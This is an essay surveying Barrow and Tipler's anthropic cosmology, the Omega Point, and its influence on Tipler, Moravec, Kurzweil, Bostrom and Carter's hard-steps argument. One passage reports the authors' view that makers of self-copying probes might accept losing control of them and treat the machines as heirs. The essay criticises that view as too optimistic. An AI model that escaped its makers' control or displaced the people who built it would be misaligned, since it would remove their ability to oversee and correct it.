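# John D. Barrow's anthropic cosmology and its influence on transhumanist and superintelligence thought

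## Barrow and Tipler's 1986 book and its anthropic principles

The cosmologists John D. Barrow and Frank J. Tipler published *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* with Oxford University Press in 1986. In more than 600 pages of physics, biology and intellectual history, they ask how the features of the universe relate to the existence of living things that can observe it. The book combines a modest point about evidence with a bold conjecture about the future of intelligence. The point, now usually called an observation selection effect, is that observers can exist only under some conditions, which biases what they see. The conjecture is that intelligence, once it has arisen, will never die out.

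The two ideas have developed separately. Tipler, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expect intelligent machines to spread through the universe. The philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom, among others, try to correct for the bias in observation and draw warnings from the result. Both lines of thought matter to transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits, including death.

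Barrow (1952–2020) was teaching astronomy at the University of Sussex when the book came out, and moved to Cambridge in 1999. Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, had trained in global general relativity, which studies space and time as a whole. That training helps explain the book's long last chapter on the far future. Almost all of time lies ahead of us, as Tipler (1994) later wrote in *The Physics of Immortality*, so a physicist who wants to describe the whole universe can hardly leave out the future. Anthropic reasoning predates the book, but Magueijo and Webb (2020), in *Obituary, Professor John D. Barrow 1952–2020*, credit the book with drawing more attention to it than the paper that named it had.

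### Carter's principles of 1974

That paper grew out of a puzzle about large numbers. In the 1930s the physicist Paul Dirac noticed that the electric force between an electron and a proton is about 10⁴⁰ times as strong as the gravitational force between them, and that the age of the universe is about 10³⁹ times the time an electron takes to orbit in an atom. He suspected that the near match of two such enormous numbers was a clue to a deeper law.

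In 1961 Robert Dicke offered a more mundane explanation of Dirac's match, as Lewis and Barnes (2021) recount in *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"*. The age of the universe is the time from its beginning until somebody measures it, not a constant of nature. Observers need carbon and other elements that form inside stars, so they cannot exist before the first stars have lived and died, and they are unlikely to exist long after most stars have burnt out. They should therefore expect to find an age of roughly one stellar lifetime. Expressing that lifetime in terms of the fundamental constants gives Dirac's match.

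The astrophysicist Brandon Carter named this kind of reasoning in a 1973 talk, published the following year. His weak principle holds that our position in space and time is privileged to the extent that our existence requires, and that we must allow for this when we interpret what we observe. His strong principle holds that the universe itself, including its fundamental constants, must allow observers to exist at some stage.

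Lewis and Barnes explain that Carter used "must" as we do when we see frost on the ground and conclude that it must be cold outside. Frost is evidence of the cold but does not cause it, and in the same way our existence is evidence about the constants. Carter's principle does not imply that the universe had to produce us.

### What Barrow and Tipler changed

Barrow and Tipler kept Carter's labels but changed his definitions. Under their Weak Anthropic Principle (WAP, p. 16), we observe only those values of "all physical and cosmological quantities" that are compatible with sites where carbon-based life can evolve, in a universe old enough for it to have done so already. Because this applies to the constants as well as to our place and date, it combines Carter's weak principle with much of his strong one.

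Their worked example, on page 18, is the size of the universe. The Big Bang left hydrogen and helium, which stars cook into carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus and scatter when they die. The life of a typical star depends only on the strength of gravity, the speed of light, Planck's constant and the mass of the proton, and is about ten billion years. A universe containing life made of these elements must therefore be about that old. Because the universe has been expanding all that time, and the edge of its observable part recedes at the speed of light, it must also be at least about ten billion light years in extent. (The figure is loose, since the heaviest stars burn out much sooner, but evolution on Earth then took about four billion years more.) Barrow and Tipler also conclude that the universe's size is no evidence of other civilizations, though people often argue that it is, because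 the universe would have to be this big to support even one.

They also put the principle in the language of probability, using Bayes' theorem. The theorem tells us how to compare two theories in the light of some evidence E:

P(theory 1 | E) / P(theory 2 | E) = [P(E | theory 1) / P(E | theory 2)] × [P(theory 1) / P(theory 2)]

Under the WAP, when we work out the middle term, the probability of the evidence on each theory, we must take into account that an observer exists to collect that evidence. A universe ten billion light years across may seem very improbable if we imagine drawing universes at random, but nearly certain to be what an observer would see.

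Anthropic reasoning can help decide between theories. In the steady-state cosmology of the 1950s, matter forms continually and the universe looks the same on average at all times. On page 17, Barrow and Tipler cite the astronomer Martin Rees's argument that nothing in such a universe would lead us to expect the timescale of cosmic expansion to be close to the lifetime of a star. In a Big Bang universe the two should be close, because that is when observers appear. The match was therefore evidence against the steady-state theory, and could have been used as such before direct observation ruled the theory out.

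The Strong Anthropic Principle (SAP) on page 21 sounds like Carter's in saying that the universe must have properties that allow life to develop in it at some stage. But Carter used "must" to express an inference, whereas Barrow and Tipler use it to express a necessity, so they have to explain where that necessity could come from. They list several possibilities on page 22. The universe may exist by design, with the goal of producing observers, a view they regard as religious and impossible to prove or disprove. Observers may be necessary to bring the universe into being, as the physicist John Wheeler proposed in his Participatory Anthropic Principle. Or perhaps our universe can exist only as one of an ensemble of universes.

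Lewis and Barnes, who admire the book's physics, call this version of the strong principle metaphysical. They think it made a necessary part of scientific method look disreputable by association. Bostrom has also complained about the book's terminology.

### A principle about the end of time

The SAP requires only that life appear, however briefly. Barrow and Tipler find this unsatisfying (p. 23). They say it would be hard to see why life had to come into existence if it then died out at our own stage of development, before it had measurably changed the universe at large. So they propose the Final Anthropic Principle (FAP), which states that intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and that, once it has arisen, "it will never die out".

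As an argument this is weak. It assumes that whatever has to happen has to happen for the sake of some lasting effect. Somebody who accepts the SAP as a plain fact about physics need not grant that, and somebody who accepts only Carter's inferential "must" has no reason to start down the road at all. The more interesting part of the work comes at the other end of the book, where Barrow and Tipler ask what it would take for the FAP to be true. By information processing they mean the running of programs, and on page 659 they lay down that life continues forever if three conditions hold:

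- Information processing continues, along at least one path through spacetime, all the way to the end of the universe.
- The total amount of information processed between now and that end is infinite.
- The amount of information stored grows without limit as the end approaches.

The path is the endless history of something that moves slower than light. Only information that could in principle reach it by signal counts towards the totals, so they cannot combine the thoughts of two civilizations forever out of contact.

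Barrow and Tipler count bits rather than years because they think a mind measures time by the succession of its thoughts (pages 660–661). If the first thought took a second and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many thoughts would fit into two seconds. A universe with a finite future could therefore contain an endless life if the processing sped up fast enough.

The condition on storage excludes life that runs forever but eventually only repeats old thoughts. A computer with three bits of memory has eight possible states. Without outside input, it must return to an earlier state by the ninth step at the latest, and it then repeats the same loop forever. A computer with a memory the size of a galaxy has vastly more states, but still a finite number, so it too must eventually loop. It could process an infinite amount of information without having a new thought after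 a certain date. Barrow and Tipler conclude on page 661 that such a machine exists "subjectively" for only a finite time, even if it never stops. To live forever in this subjective sense, life must always be able to think something new, which requires its memory to keep growing.

The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for processing each bit, proportional to the temperature at which the computer works. At the present temperature of space, about three degrees above absolute zero, converting the whole mass of the Earth into energy would provide enough to process roughly 10⁶⁴ bits (pages 661–662), far short of the infinite total the FAP requires. Whether an infinite total is possible depends on how temperature and available energy change in the far future, so the FAP places requirements on cosmology.

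### Persons as programs, machines as heirs

Barrow and Tipler accept that if life is the running of programs, as they define it, it does not much matter what the programs run on. On page 659 they write that a human being is a program designed for particular hardware, the human body, and that the program is the essence of the person. One could in principle store it in a book or on a computer disk. They suggest that this program is what religious people have called the soul. But they add that most of the subprograms in a human being exist only because of the peculiarities of the human body. Intelligent programs of other kinds would probably lack them, so a mind that could run in the far future might not be much like ours.

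The universe will end up either extremely cold or extremely hot, and *Homo sapiens* can survive neither. On page 615 Barrow and Tipler accept that our species must become extinct, but they deny that everything we care about must disappear too. They argue that, from a behavioural point of view, we can regard intelligent machines as people. Such machines "may be our ultimate heirs". Under certain circumstances they could survive conditions that would destroy any organism, and they may carry on human civilization and values indefinitely.

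These two ideas, the person as a portable program and the machine as heir, recur throughout later writing about a future of intelligent machines, but the physics here concerns only whether some computation can continue. It does not show whether a copy of someone's program would be that person, or whether anything would be conscious while it ran. Barrow and Tipler set those questions aside with the words "from the behavioural point of view". The survival of the machines also does not guarantee that our values would survive, because a machine could meet all three conditions for endless life and care about nothing that we care about.

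### Caution, ridicule and a reply

Barrow and Tipler call both the SAP and the FAP "quite speculative" and deny that either is a well-established principle of physics (p. 23). They also remark that scientists like to formulate many consistent possibilities, including ones that exclude each other, and use observation to decide among them (p. 15). They say it would be unwise to infer their own views from what they have written.

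The warnings did not impress Martin Gardner, a well-known writer on mathematics and critic of pseudoscience. In The New York Review of Books of 8 May 1986, he called the book long, fascinating and exasperating. He thought the WAP was true but empty, and joked that he could deduce the positions of his ears and nose from the fact that he wore spectacles. He considered successful "anthropic" predictions to be ordinary reasoning under a grander name. He also cited the physicist Heinz Pagels, who held that the inflationary theory of the early universe really explained why the cosmos looks the same in all directions, while the anthropic principle explained nothing. Gardner thought the FAP took Barrow and Tipler out of science and into "metaphysics and fantasy", and he proposed renaming it the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle, or CRAP.

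Gardner was unfair about the WAP. He wrote that Barrow and Tipler "readily admit" it to be a trivial tautology. They concede on page 16 that it is uncontroversial, but on the next page they deny that it is a tautology and use the steady-state universe to show why. Later work in physics supports their view better than his. The memorial essay *On John Barrow (1952-2020)* (2020), on the website Centauri Dreams, recalls that in 1987 Steven Weinberg used weak anthropic reasoning to set an upper limit on the energy of empty space, and that the value since measured is below that limit. The same essay classes the FAP as "entertaining metaphysics", a milder version of Gardner's verdict.

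Tipler alone signed a reply, which appeared in The New York Review of Books on 4 December 1986. He cited a result of Carter's as a WAP prediction that was neither obvious nor trivial. It relates the number of improbable steps in the evolution of intelligence to how long the Earth will remain habitable. He wrote that the FAP "merely hypothesizes that the laws of physics are benign" and permit machine intelligence to continue forever. He argued that the FAP was also testable, since it implied that the universe must one day collapse and that the masses of elementary particles must follow a certain pattern.

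Tipler was right that a theory that forbids the universe to expand forever risks being proved wrong. But his summary also weakened the FAP. He claimed in the letter only that physics allows intelligence to last, whereas the FAP in the book holds that intelligence must arise and will never die out. Many people could accept the weaker claim, but it doesn't assure them that anything will survive.

Tipler also went further than the book in his claims about machines. He argued that human beings are a kind of intelligent machine, so a metal one would be a person, and restricting its reproduction would be no more acceptable than restricting a human being's because of skin colour. Gardner's entire published reply was "I'm speechless."

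### What Barrow believed

Barrow's own attitude is less clear. Scientific American's obituary presents the book as the centrepiece of an effort to bring teleology, the consideration of final as well as initial states, back into physical science. Magueijo and Webb, who worked with him, remember his "disarming lack of dogmatism" about anthropic ideas and report that he never mentioned to either of them any religious overtones he may have seen in his work. These accounts are compatible, since one can find final states worth studying without believing that they must contain life.

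In *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes* (2003), Barrow and Hervik returned to the question of whether computation could continue forever. They found that it could in a universe that expands at slightly different rates in different directions. Light travelling in one direction cools faster than light travelling in another, and a civilization could use the temperature difference to run its machines. The result holds only if there is no cosmological constant, the term in Einstein's equations that makes expansion accelerate when it is positive. If there is one, as observations already suggested, information processing must eventually end. Barrow and Hervik put the word "life" in quotation marks and did not appeal to any principle that life must survive.

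A year later, on 2 November 2004, Barrow gave a general audience the same message in his Gresham College lecture *The once and future universe*. He again defined living forever as, at minimum, processing infinitely many bits, and then said that "in an accelerating universe, life always dies out". He kept the 1986 definition but rejected the conjecture on the basis of observations, much as page 15 of the book had said a scientist should.

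In the acknowledgments to his 1994 book, Tipler says he owes his greatest intellectual debt to Barrow, with whom he had published "an earlier version of the Omega Point Theory". According to this theory, life will process an infinite amount of information before a collapsing universe reaches its single final point. Their joint publication is not evidence that Barrow believed the theory, but Tipler believed it by the time he wrote the 1994 book. He worked out the future of the universe by assuming what the 1986 book had offered as a speculation to examine.

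## The view that intelligence will fill the universe and last for ever: Tipler, Moravec and Kurzweil

Intelligence would have to spread beyond the Earth before it could decide how the universe ends, and Chapter 9 of the 1986 book describes how that spread could begin. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a machine could, in theory, build anything for which it had materials and instructions, including a copy of itself. Barrow and Tipler imagine putting such a machine, with human-level intelligence, on a spacecraft, and call the result a von Neumann probe (p. 579).

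### Filling the Galaxy

On reaching a star, the probe would mine asteroids and comets, build several copies of itself and send them to other stars to do the same. Its makers would pay only for the first launch. The probe could also found colonies without carrying colonists. It would make a fertilized egg cell from a stored genetic code, and robots would raise the child in a space station the probe had built (p. 580).

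The main estimate assumes only 1980s rockets. By swinging past Jupiter and then the Sun, a chemical rocket could leave the solar system at about 90 kilometres per second, or three ten-thousandths of the speed of light. The probe would take at least 10,000 years to reach the nearest stars, but successive generations of its copies would cover the Galaxy within 300 million years. Probes that travelled at a twentieth of the speed of light and spent a century at each stop building copies would need only four million years. Barrow and Tipler suggest launching three slow probes for a total of about $30 billion, roughly the cost of the Apollo programme. They write on page 578 that the state of our computers, not our rockets, prevents us from starting tomorrow.

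Even 300 million years is short compared with the age of the Galaxy. If another civilization had arisen well before ours and launched one successful probe, its machines should already be here. They are not, so Barrow and Tipler conclude that we are probably the only technological species in the Galaxy. If they are right, the future of intelligence in the Galaxy depends on us. The astronomer Michael Hart had already made a similar argument from the absence of visitors. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains that Tipler's self-copying machines strengthened the argument because they use local materials at every stop.

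The timescale is less certain than it looks. Carl Sagan and William Newman modelled colonization as a slow diffusion from star to star and still estimated that it would take less than a billion years, which Barrow and Tipler take as confirmation. But in a note at the end of their chapter, they admit that the same model gives about ten billion years if one ignores the gaps between stars, "a number which would invalidate our argument". They keep the lower figure, as Newman and Sagan did.

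Sagan and Newman suggested that advanced civilizations choose not to colonize, or suppress the technology. Barrow and Tipler reply that the members of a civilization don't all share the same goals. They argue that if raw materials keep getting cheaper relative to wages, as they had for 150 years, then in 800 years a probe will be as affordable as a home computer was in 1985 (p. 583), and somebody will launch one. Their argument therefore requires only that no civilization manages to stop every member who wants to expand, even if most civilizations are not expansionist.

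In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler repeats that if extraterrestrials existed, they would be here. He also argues that the evolution of *Homo sapiens* was inevitable, because physics is fundamentally deterministic and the initial state of the universe determined everything that followed. Intelligence could then be both extremely rare and certain to arise, as the FAP requires.

### Why the machines' makers might let them go

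Barrow and Tipler consider whether a civilization might refuse to build probes for fear of losing control of them (p. 595). A copying error, for example, could leave out the program that keeps a probe obedient. The makers could tie that program so closely to the rest of the probe's programming that a probe without it could not reproduce. Or they could send probes less intelligent than the colonists the probes create, so that the colonists could destroy any rogues. But Barrow and Tipler think the makers would most likely not mind losing control, since they would see the probes as people and as their heirs.

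They also argue that we would benefit from building robots far more intelligent than ourselves, because the economic theory of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything (pp. 595–596). They think we should fear our robot descendants no more than our biological ones, although it would be unwise to attack or enslave the robots.

This is too optimistic. Comparative advantage means that both sides can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger side will trade when it could take what it wants, or that the weaker side will earn enough to pay for the land and energy it needs. The safeguards against copying errors also assume that somebody has already written a control program that works. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses von Neumann probes to estimate how much of the universe a superintelligence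 could reach, but that alone is not evidence that he drew on Tipler, since the idea had circulated widely by then. Bostrom also worries far more than Tipler about what a superintelligence would do with the parts of the universe it reached.

### How the Omega Point is supposed to work

As life spread beyond the Galaxy, it would occupy a growing sphere. It would use up the matter in the middle, so most activity would be near the surface. If the universe is closed, meaning finite in volume and bound to collapse, life would eventually fill all of it. Its parts could then lose contact with one another, and it could run out of energy.

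In an ordinary collapse of the universe, light from distant regions does not have time to arrive before the end. Each observer can communicate with an ever smaller region, whose volume shrinks faster than its energy density rises, so the energy within reach falls towards zero (p. 668). Observers could not have infinitely many thoughts, however fast they thought.

Barrow and Tipler look for a solution in a type of collapse called Mixmaster, in which the universe contracts at different rates in different directions and these rates change chaotically. At some stages, light can cross the whole universe in one direction. If this happens in every direction, infinitely many times, all regions stay in contact and all their histories end at the same point. Almost no collapsing universe would do this if left alone. But small forces can have large effects in a chaotic system, so a civilization that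 occupied the whole universe might steer the collapse by applying them at the right moments (p. 673).

Uneven contraction would also supply the energy, because it heats radiation more in one direction than in another, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. This source, called shear energy, grows very rapidly near the end.

The calculation on page 667 compares the growth in energy with the rising cost of each bit. Let t be the time left before the end:

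- The power available grows as t^(−2).
- The temperature grows as t^(−1/3), and the minimum energy per bit grows with it.
- Dividing power by temperature, the maximum rate of processing grows as t^(−2) ÷ t^(−1/3) = t^(−5/3).
- Adding this up from now until a time t before the end gives a total that grows as t^(−2/3).

As the remaining time t approaches zero, the total grows without limit, rising by a factor of about 100 each time t falls by a factor of 1,000. Life would therefore never end if measured in thoughts, although the universe would end after a finite time as measured by a clock.

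Waste heat makes things worse but does not change the result. Life that fills the universe has nowhere outside itself to dump heat, so the heat goes into the background radiation. The temperature and the total then both rise as t^(−1/2), so the total is still infinite at the end (p. 668).

However, the sum gives only a thermodynamic upper limit and doesn't show how to build a computer that could reach it. Solid matter would no longer exist, so memory would have to consist of particles in ever more energetic states, which might not exist. The direction of collapse must also keep changing right to the end. If quantum gravity stopped the changes any finite time before then, there would be only finitely many (p. 666). Finally, the universe must collapse, which the discovery that its expansion is accelerating makes unlikely.

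### What Tipler added in 1994

God is marginal in the 1986 account of the Omega Point. In a footnote quoted in Counterbalance's *The Strong Anthropic Principle*, Barrow and Tipler describe life at that point as omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient. Tipler starts from this idea in *The Physics of Immortality*. In the opening, quoted in *By Computer and Spacecraft to God and Eternity*, he promises "a testable physical theory" of a God who has those three attributes and will one day bring all of us back to life. Edwards observes in *The Final Anthropic Principle* that the Omega Point came to be identified with God gradually, and more through Tipler than Barrow.

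In a 1995 review of Tipler for the London Review of Books, John Leslie describes the result as the union of infinitely many loving minds. Their power and knowledge would come from life controlling all matter and storing an infinite amount of information. Their love needs a separate argument, since nothing in the mechanism requires its operators to be kind.

The resurrection depends on the unlimited memory available near the end of the universe. A human body is finite in size and energy, so it can be in only a finite number of distinguishable quantum states, which Tipler puts at no more than 10 to the power 10⁴⁵. No computer we could build could handle a list that long, but a memory that grows without limit will eventually have room for it. The computers of the far future could therefore run an exact simulation, or emulation, of every possible human being. This would include everyone who ever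 lived, even without any records of the dead.

Many people would object that an exact copy of a dead person is somebody else. If the copy had existed while the person was alive, hurting one would not have hurt the other, so it is unclear why the copy's happiness should console the person who died.

Tipler replies that a person's identity over time depends on their pattern, not their matter, which the body replaces throughout life anyway. He also appeals to quantum mechanics, in which swapping two atoms in the same quantum state changes nothing in the world. The same holds for larger systems, so no physical fact could make a perfect duplicate of a person a mere copy rather than the same person.

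The second part of this reply is weaker than it seems. A simulation of a body is not in the same quantum state as the body, because it runs on a different machine. So Tipler still has to assume that a person is a program, which his critic denies. The objection also concerns a person's history more than their present state. Two perfect duplicates of you, woken in different rooms, would soon have different thoughts, and they could not both be the one person who went to sleep. Simulating every possible person makes the problem worse, because your duplicate would be among them even if you had never been born.

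Tipler also has to explain why future beings would choose to resurrect us. He argues that cooperation wins in the long run and that resurrection would take a trivial share of the available resources. But selfish strategies can do well once there are plenty of cooperators to exploit. And if resurrection takes so few resources that any kind being could do it, a cruel being could do it too.

Tipler thinks the loss of our species would matter little compared with intelligence filling the universe and lasting for ever. He writes that "what is humanly important is the fact that we think and feel," whatever bodily form the personality takes.

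### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted a similar future based on engineering. In *Mind Children* (1988), he compared the retina's work with that of computer vision programs and scaled the result up to the whole brain. He estimated that a computer would need to perform about ten trillion operations per second to match a human, and expected personal computers to be that powerful by around 2030.

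Moravec also described how a person might move into a machine. A robot surgeon measures a thin layer of the brain, writes a program that behaves the same way, and lets the conscious patient switch between the two to check that nothing feels different. It then removes the tissue and moves to the next layer. Like Tipler, Moravec held that a person is a pattern: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved." His procedure never leaves a complete copy beside the original, though it would persuade few people who think the tissue itself matters.

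*Mind Children* also proposed resurrection. Superintelligent archaeologists, with instruments far better than ours, might reconstruct the dead from the physical traces they left, and huge simulators might do this for whole populations. This reconstruction depends on what the person actually did, whereas Tipler's need not. But it can work only if enough of the traces survive.

In *Robot* (1999), Moravec described the machines spreading into space, where they compete for matter and energy and rebuild both into ever more efficient computers. Eventually a region of almost pure thought expands at nearly the speed of light. This region is much like the growing sphere of the 1986 book, but it does not depend on the universe ending in a particular way. Moravec regarded these machines as our children and was content for them to replace us.

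### Kurzweil's sixth epoch

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil divides history into six epochs according to where information is stored. In the first four, it is stored in atoms, then DNA, then brains, then technology. In the fifth, humans merge with their technology. In the sixth, the universe "wakes up" as intelligence spreads outwards and reorganizes matter and energy for computation.

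Kurzweil expects this because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In his view, each generation of technology helps build the next, so progress is exponential. Eventually, the matter near us will compute as much as physics allows, and intelligence can then grow only by taking over more matter. It will expand at the speed of light, or faster if there is a way round that limit. Like Tipler, Kurzweil takes the absence of visible cosmic engineering as a sign that we are probably alone.

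*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps Kurzweil's six epochs and his old dates, with human-level AI by 2029 and the merger by 2045. It also describes a chatbot that draws on his late father's writings, which Kurzweil regards as an early step towards much fuller re-creations of the dead. He is more cautious than Tipler about copies. He accepts that a duplicate made while you are still alive would not be you, but thinks you would survive a gradual replacement.

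Barrow and Tipler are more careful than Kurzweil about growth, and say on page 664 that the laws of physics forbid perpetual exponential growth. If a civilization cannot travel faster than light, its resources can grow at most in proportion to the volume of an expanding sphere, which increases as the cube of time. So even if Kurzweil is right about the fifth epoch, his exponential curve cannot continue far into the sixth unless the speed of light can be exceeded.

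### Who took what from whom

The best-documented influences are older writers. Barrow and Tipler took the name "Omega Point" from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, whom they discuss at length (pp. 195–204). They say that the study of life in the far future "became a branch of physics" with a 1979 paper by Freeman Dyson (p. 658). They also discuss J. D. Bernal, the crystallographer who in 1929 imagined minds leaving the human body and spreading through space. They relied on AI research too, citing Marvin Minsky, Donald Michie and a survey of computer scientists on when to expect a human-level machine.

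The evidence of influence between Tipler and Moravec is thinner. The index of the 1986 book has no entry for Moravec. *Mind Children* proposed resurrection by superintelligence six years before *The Physics of Immortality*, but "The Omega Point as Eschaton", published in the journal *Zygon* in 1989, already contained Tipler's version. Tipler could have borrowed the idea in the year between *Mind Children* and his paper, but it is equally plausible that he reached it alone. Once you treat a person as a program and expect almost unlimited computers, running the program again is an obvious next step. Kurzweil argues from trends in computing and does not rely on Tipler's cosmology, so the similarity between the futures they predict is not evidence of borrowing either.

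### Reception

Academic readers of the 1994 book were mostly hostile. Birtel, in *Zygon*, describes responses "ranging from outrage to incredulity". York's *Something to Offend Everyone* (1995), in the same journal, found the book an affront to physics, theology and common sense, but stimulating. The philosopher Graham Oppy reports in *Colonising the Galaxies* that some people wondered whether the theory was an elaborate joke. He exempts Dyson's work on the far future from most of his criticism.

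Transhumanists took the book more seriously, but most accepted only part of it. In August 1998 someone on the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist movement, asked for a summary of it. Anders Sandberg (1998), who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, replied that the possibility of an Omega Point under certain conditions was "fairly accepted". People might doubt that life could colonize everything or survive as a plasma, but he considered these mainly technical problems. Tipler's further claim that an Omega Point must happen is much harder to defend.

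A review on Fourmilab, the website of the software entrepreneur John Walker, objects at a similar point. The reviewer can easily imagine von Neumann probes, AI surpassing human intelligence within 50 years and life filling the universe, but finds gaping holes in the argument from there to the Omega Point. He adds that others had already described the earlier steps more clearly.

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, gave the theory its most respectable support in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). He started from the principle that the laws of physics permit a computer that can simulate any physically possible environment. Such a computer needs unlimited memory and an unlimited number of steps, and the only known cosmology that seemed to provide both was one in which the universe collapses to an omega point. Deutsch therefore accepted the cosmology, but he rejected Tipler's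 God and promise of resurrection, arguing that we cannot know now what people in the far future will understand or want.

Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist writing for the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, prefers Deutsch's account to Tipler's, which he thinks stretches its analogies too far. He calls his own position "Soft Tiplerianism" and names Teilhard, Tipler and Kurzweil among his sources. He hopes that future technology will resurrect the dead, but he doesn't commit to how. Leaving the method open protects this hope from unfavourable findings in cosmology, but it also gives up what Tipler was proudest of, a theory that observation could test.

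The astrophysicist and science writer Adam Becker attacks these ideas in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that Kurzweil extends trends that are bound to level off, that enthusiasts underrate how hostile space is, and that such futures appeal to people because they promise an escape from death. The last point may well explain why people believe in these futures, but it isn't evidence for or against them. The point about trends is stronger. Barrow and Tipler calculated that, if science kept growing at its current rate, it would exhaust the resources of the solar system in about 5,000 years (p. 600). They concluded that any advanced civilization must expand to the stars, but it seems at least as likely that the growth would slow down.

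## The view that anthropic reasoning corrects for bias: Carter, Leslie, Bostrom and Ćirković

Tipler, Moravec and Kurzweil argue from physics or engineering to a future full of minds. Carter and the philosophers who took up his work start from the more ordinary problem that the way we get our evidence can distort it. Suppose wheat keeps disappearing from a barn, and you set a trap to find out whether mice or rats are taking it. You catch a mouse. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, points out that if you had only a mousetrap, you learn almost nothing from the catch, because you would probably have caught a mouse either way.

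People easily make the same mistake when they infer from Earth that habitable planets usually have life. Earth is the only planet we know to be habitable, and we could not have started our survey on a lifeless one. More evidence of the same kind would not help. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, imagines asking every intelligent being in the cosmos, by telepathy, whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. They would all say yes, and we still would not know how often it evolves. Our existence would count against a theory only if the theory made intelligent life so improbable that it would probably have arisen nowhere.

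None of this requires the universe to have a purpose. Bostrom calls anthropic reasoning "counter-teleological", because observers have less need to explain something by design if they were bound to observe it anyway. Carter regretted the word "anthropic" and thought "self-selection principle" might have been better, since an extraterrestrial civilization would have to make the same correction. You can therefore think the FAP absurd and still accept the lesson of the mousetrap. People start to disagree when that lesson is used to draw conclusions about how life evolved and how long humanity will last.

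### Hard steps in evolution

Carter noticed that evolution took about half the Sun's lifetime to produce us, or about 4.5 billion of the roughly ten billion years for which the Sun can burn hydrogen. Barrow and Tipler explain his argument in section 8.7 of the 1986 book (pp. 556–570). Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, while the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak. If the two timescales are unrelated, the average time that intelligence needs to evolve is probably either much shorter or much longer than the Sun's lifetime.

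If intelligence usually took much less time to evolve than a planet like ours stays habitable, we would expect to find ourselves on a young Earth. If it usually took much longer, most such planets would become uninhabitable before intelligence appeared, and on the few exceptions it would typically appear late. Earth fits the second case, so Carter concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

On this view, evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares this to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy if you have hundreds of throws but hard if you have only a dozen. Suppose there are n hard steps and the planet stays habitable for a total time T:

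- The probability that any one step has happened by time t is small and grows in proportion to t.
- The probability that all n have happened by then grows as tⁿ.
- On the rare planets where all n happen before T, the probability that they have happened by time t is (t/T)ⁿ.
- The average finishing time on those planets is T × n/(n + 1), which leaves T/(n + 1).
- The time left is therefore roughly the time already taken divided by n.

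Barrow and Tipler looked for traits that evolved only once, depend on many genes and are essential for intelligent life (pp. 561–562). They chose traits that depend on many genes because they thought complex traits rarely vanish without leaving a trace in some surviving lineage. Ten steps seemed to qualify: the genetic code, aerobic respiration, the fermentation of glucose, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, mitochondria, the structures that separate chromosomes in dividing cells, a precursor of the eye, the internal skeleton, the chordates (the group that includes vertebrates) and *Homo sapiens*. Dividing 4.5 billion years by ten gives an estimate of about 450 million years left for the biosphere.

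They also made a much bolder estimate by assuming that the human genome contains 110,000 genes, each so improbable that it would evolve only once, which left just 41,000 years (p. 566). Biologists now count only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, but correcting the number would not fix the estimate. Many other genomes might have produced a species able to ask the same question, and we cannot infer from the improbability of ours how long evolution takes to produce any of them. Barrow and Tipler make a similar point on the same page when they say that Elizabeth II need not be amazed to be queen, since somebody has to be the monarch.

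They complain that Carter rejected a short future for the biosphere but "gave no reason for doing so", and compare him to the nineteenth-century physicists who refused to believe the Earth was very old. But Carter had given a reason. If half of the habitable time remains, the chance of having already finished n hard steps is 1/2ⁿ, or a quarter for two steps but less than one in a thousand for ten. He admitted that the climate might fail long before the Sun did, but thought it ad hoc to assume so. He preferred to believe that only one or two steps were hard and that other landmarks, such as the placenta, were easier than they looked or unnecessary. Civilization might, for example, have arisen just as well among egg-laying animals.

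Barrow and Tipler were closer to the truth about the climate. They cited a computer model in which oxygen builds up until, in about 200 million years, fires destroy most land plants, but they warned that the model left out too much to be trusted. Later studies found a different danger, the gradual brightening of the Sun. By 2007 Carter accepted that only about one billion habitable years might remain, rather than five, and raised his estimate to between four and eight hard steps, with five or six fitting best. Ten steps are not ruled out, since the chance of finishing them with at least a billion years left would be about 13%.

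The dates of the steps provide another test, because hard steps should on average be evenly spaced. Carter's six candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesizing bacteria, cells with nuclei, sex, large animals and civilization, and the gaps between them average about 0.8 billion years. But Carter notes that the random scatter in each date should be at least as large as the average gap. Many other lists would therefore pass the test too, which weakens the support it provides.

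Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. They credit Barrow and Tipler with the criteria for identifying them but reject the inference that a step was improbable because it seems to have happened only once. Extinction may have erased the other cases. For instance, the amoeba *Paulinella* gained photosynthesis independently of the ancestors of plants, and only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed. The first organisms to evolve an innovation may also prevent others from evolving it later, by filling the available niches or changing the environment. The origin of life may be an example, since the oxygen that living things released destroyed the conditions in which life began.

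Mills and colleagues propose that humans arrived so late because the Earth became fit for them only recently, after long changes in its atmosphere and surface. They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter. Large animals need oxygen, and Carter had already considered the objection that low oxygen levels held evolution back. He replied that oxygen probably rose because of a hard step in evolution, perhaps sex. If it rose instead through slow processes that would happen on most planets like ours, most of the evidence for hard steps disappears. The argument for our rarity therefore depends on the assumption that luck affected the timing of evolution more than geology did.

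### The doomsday argument

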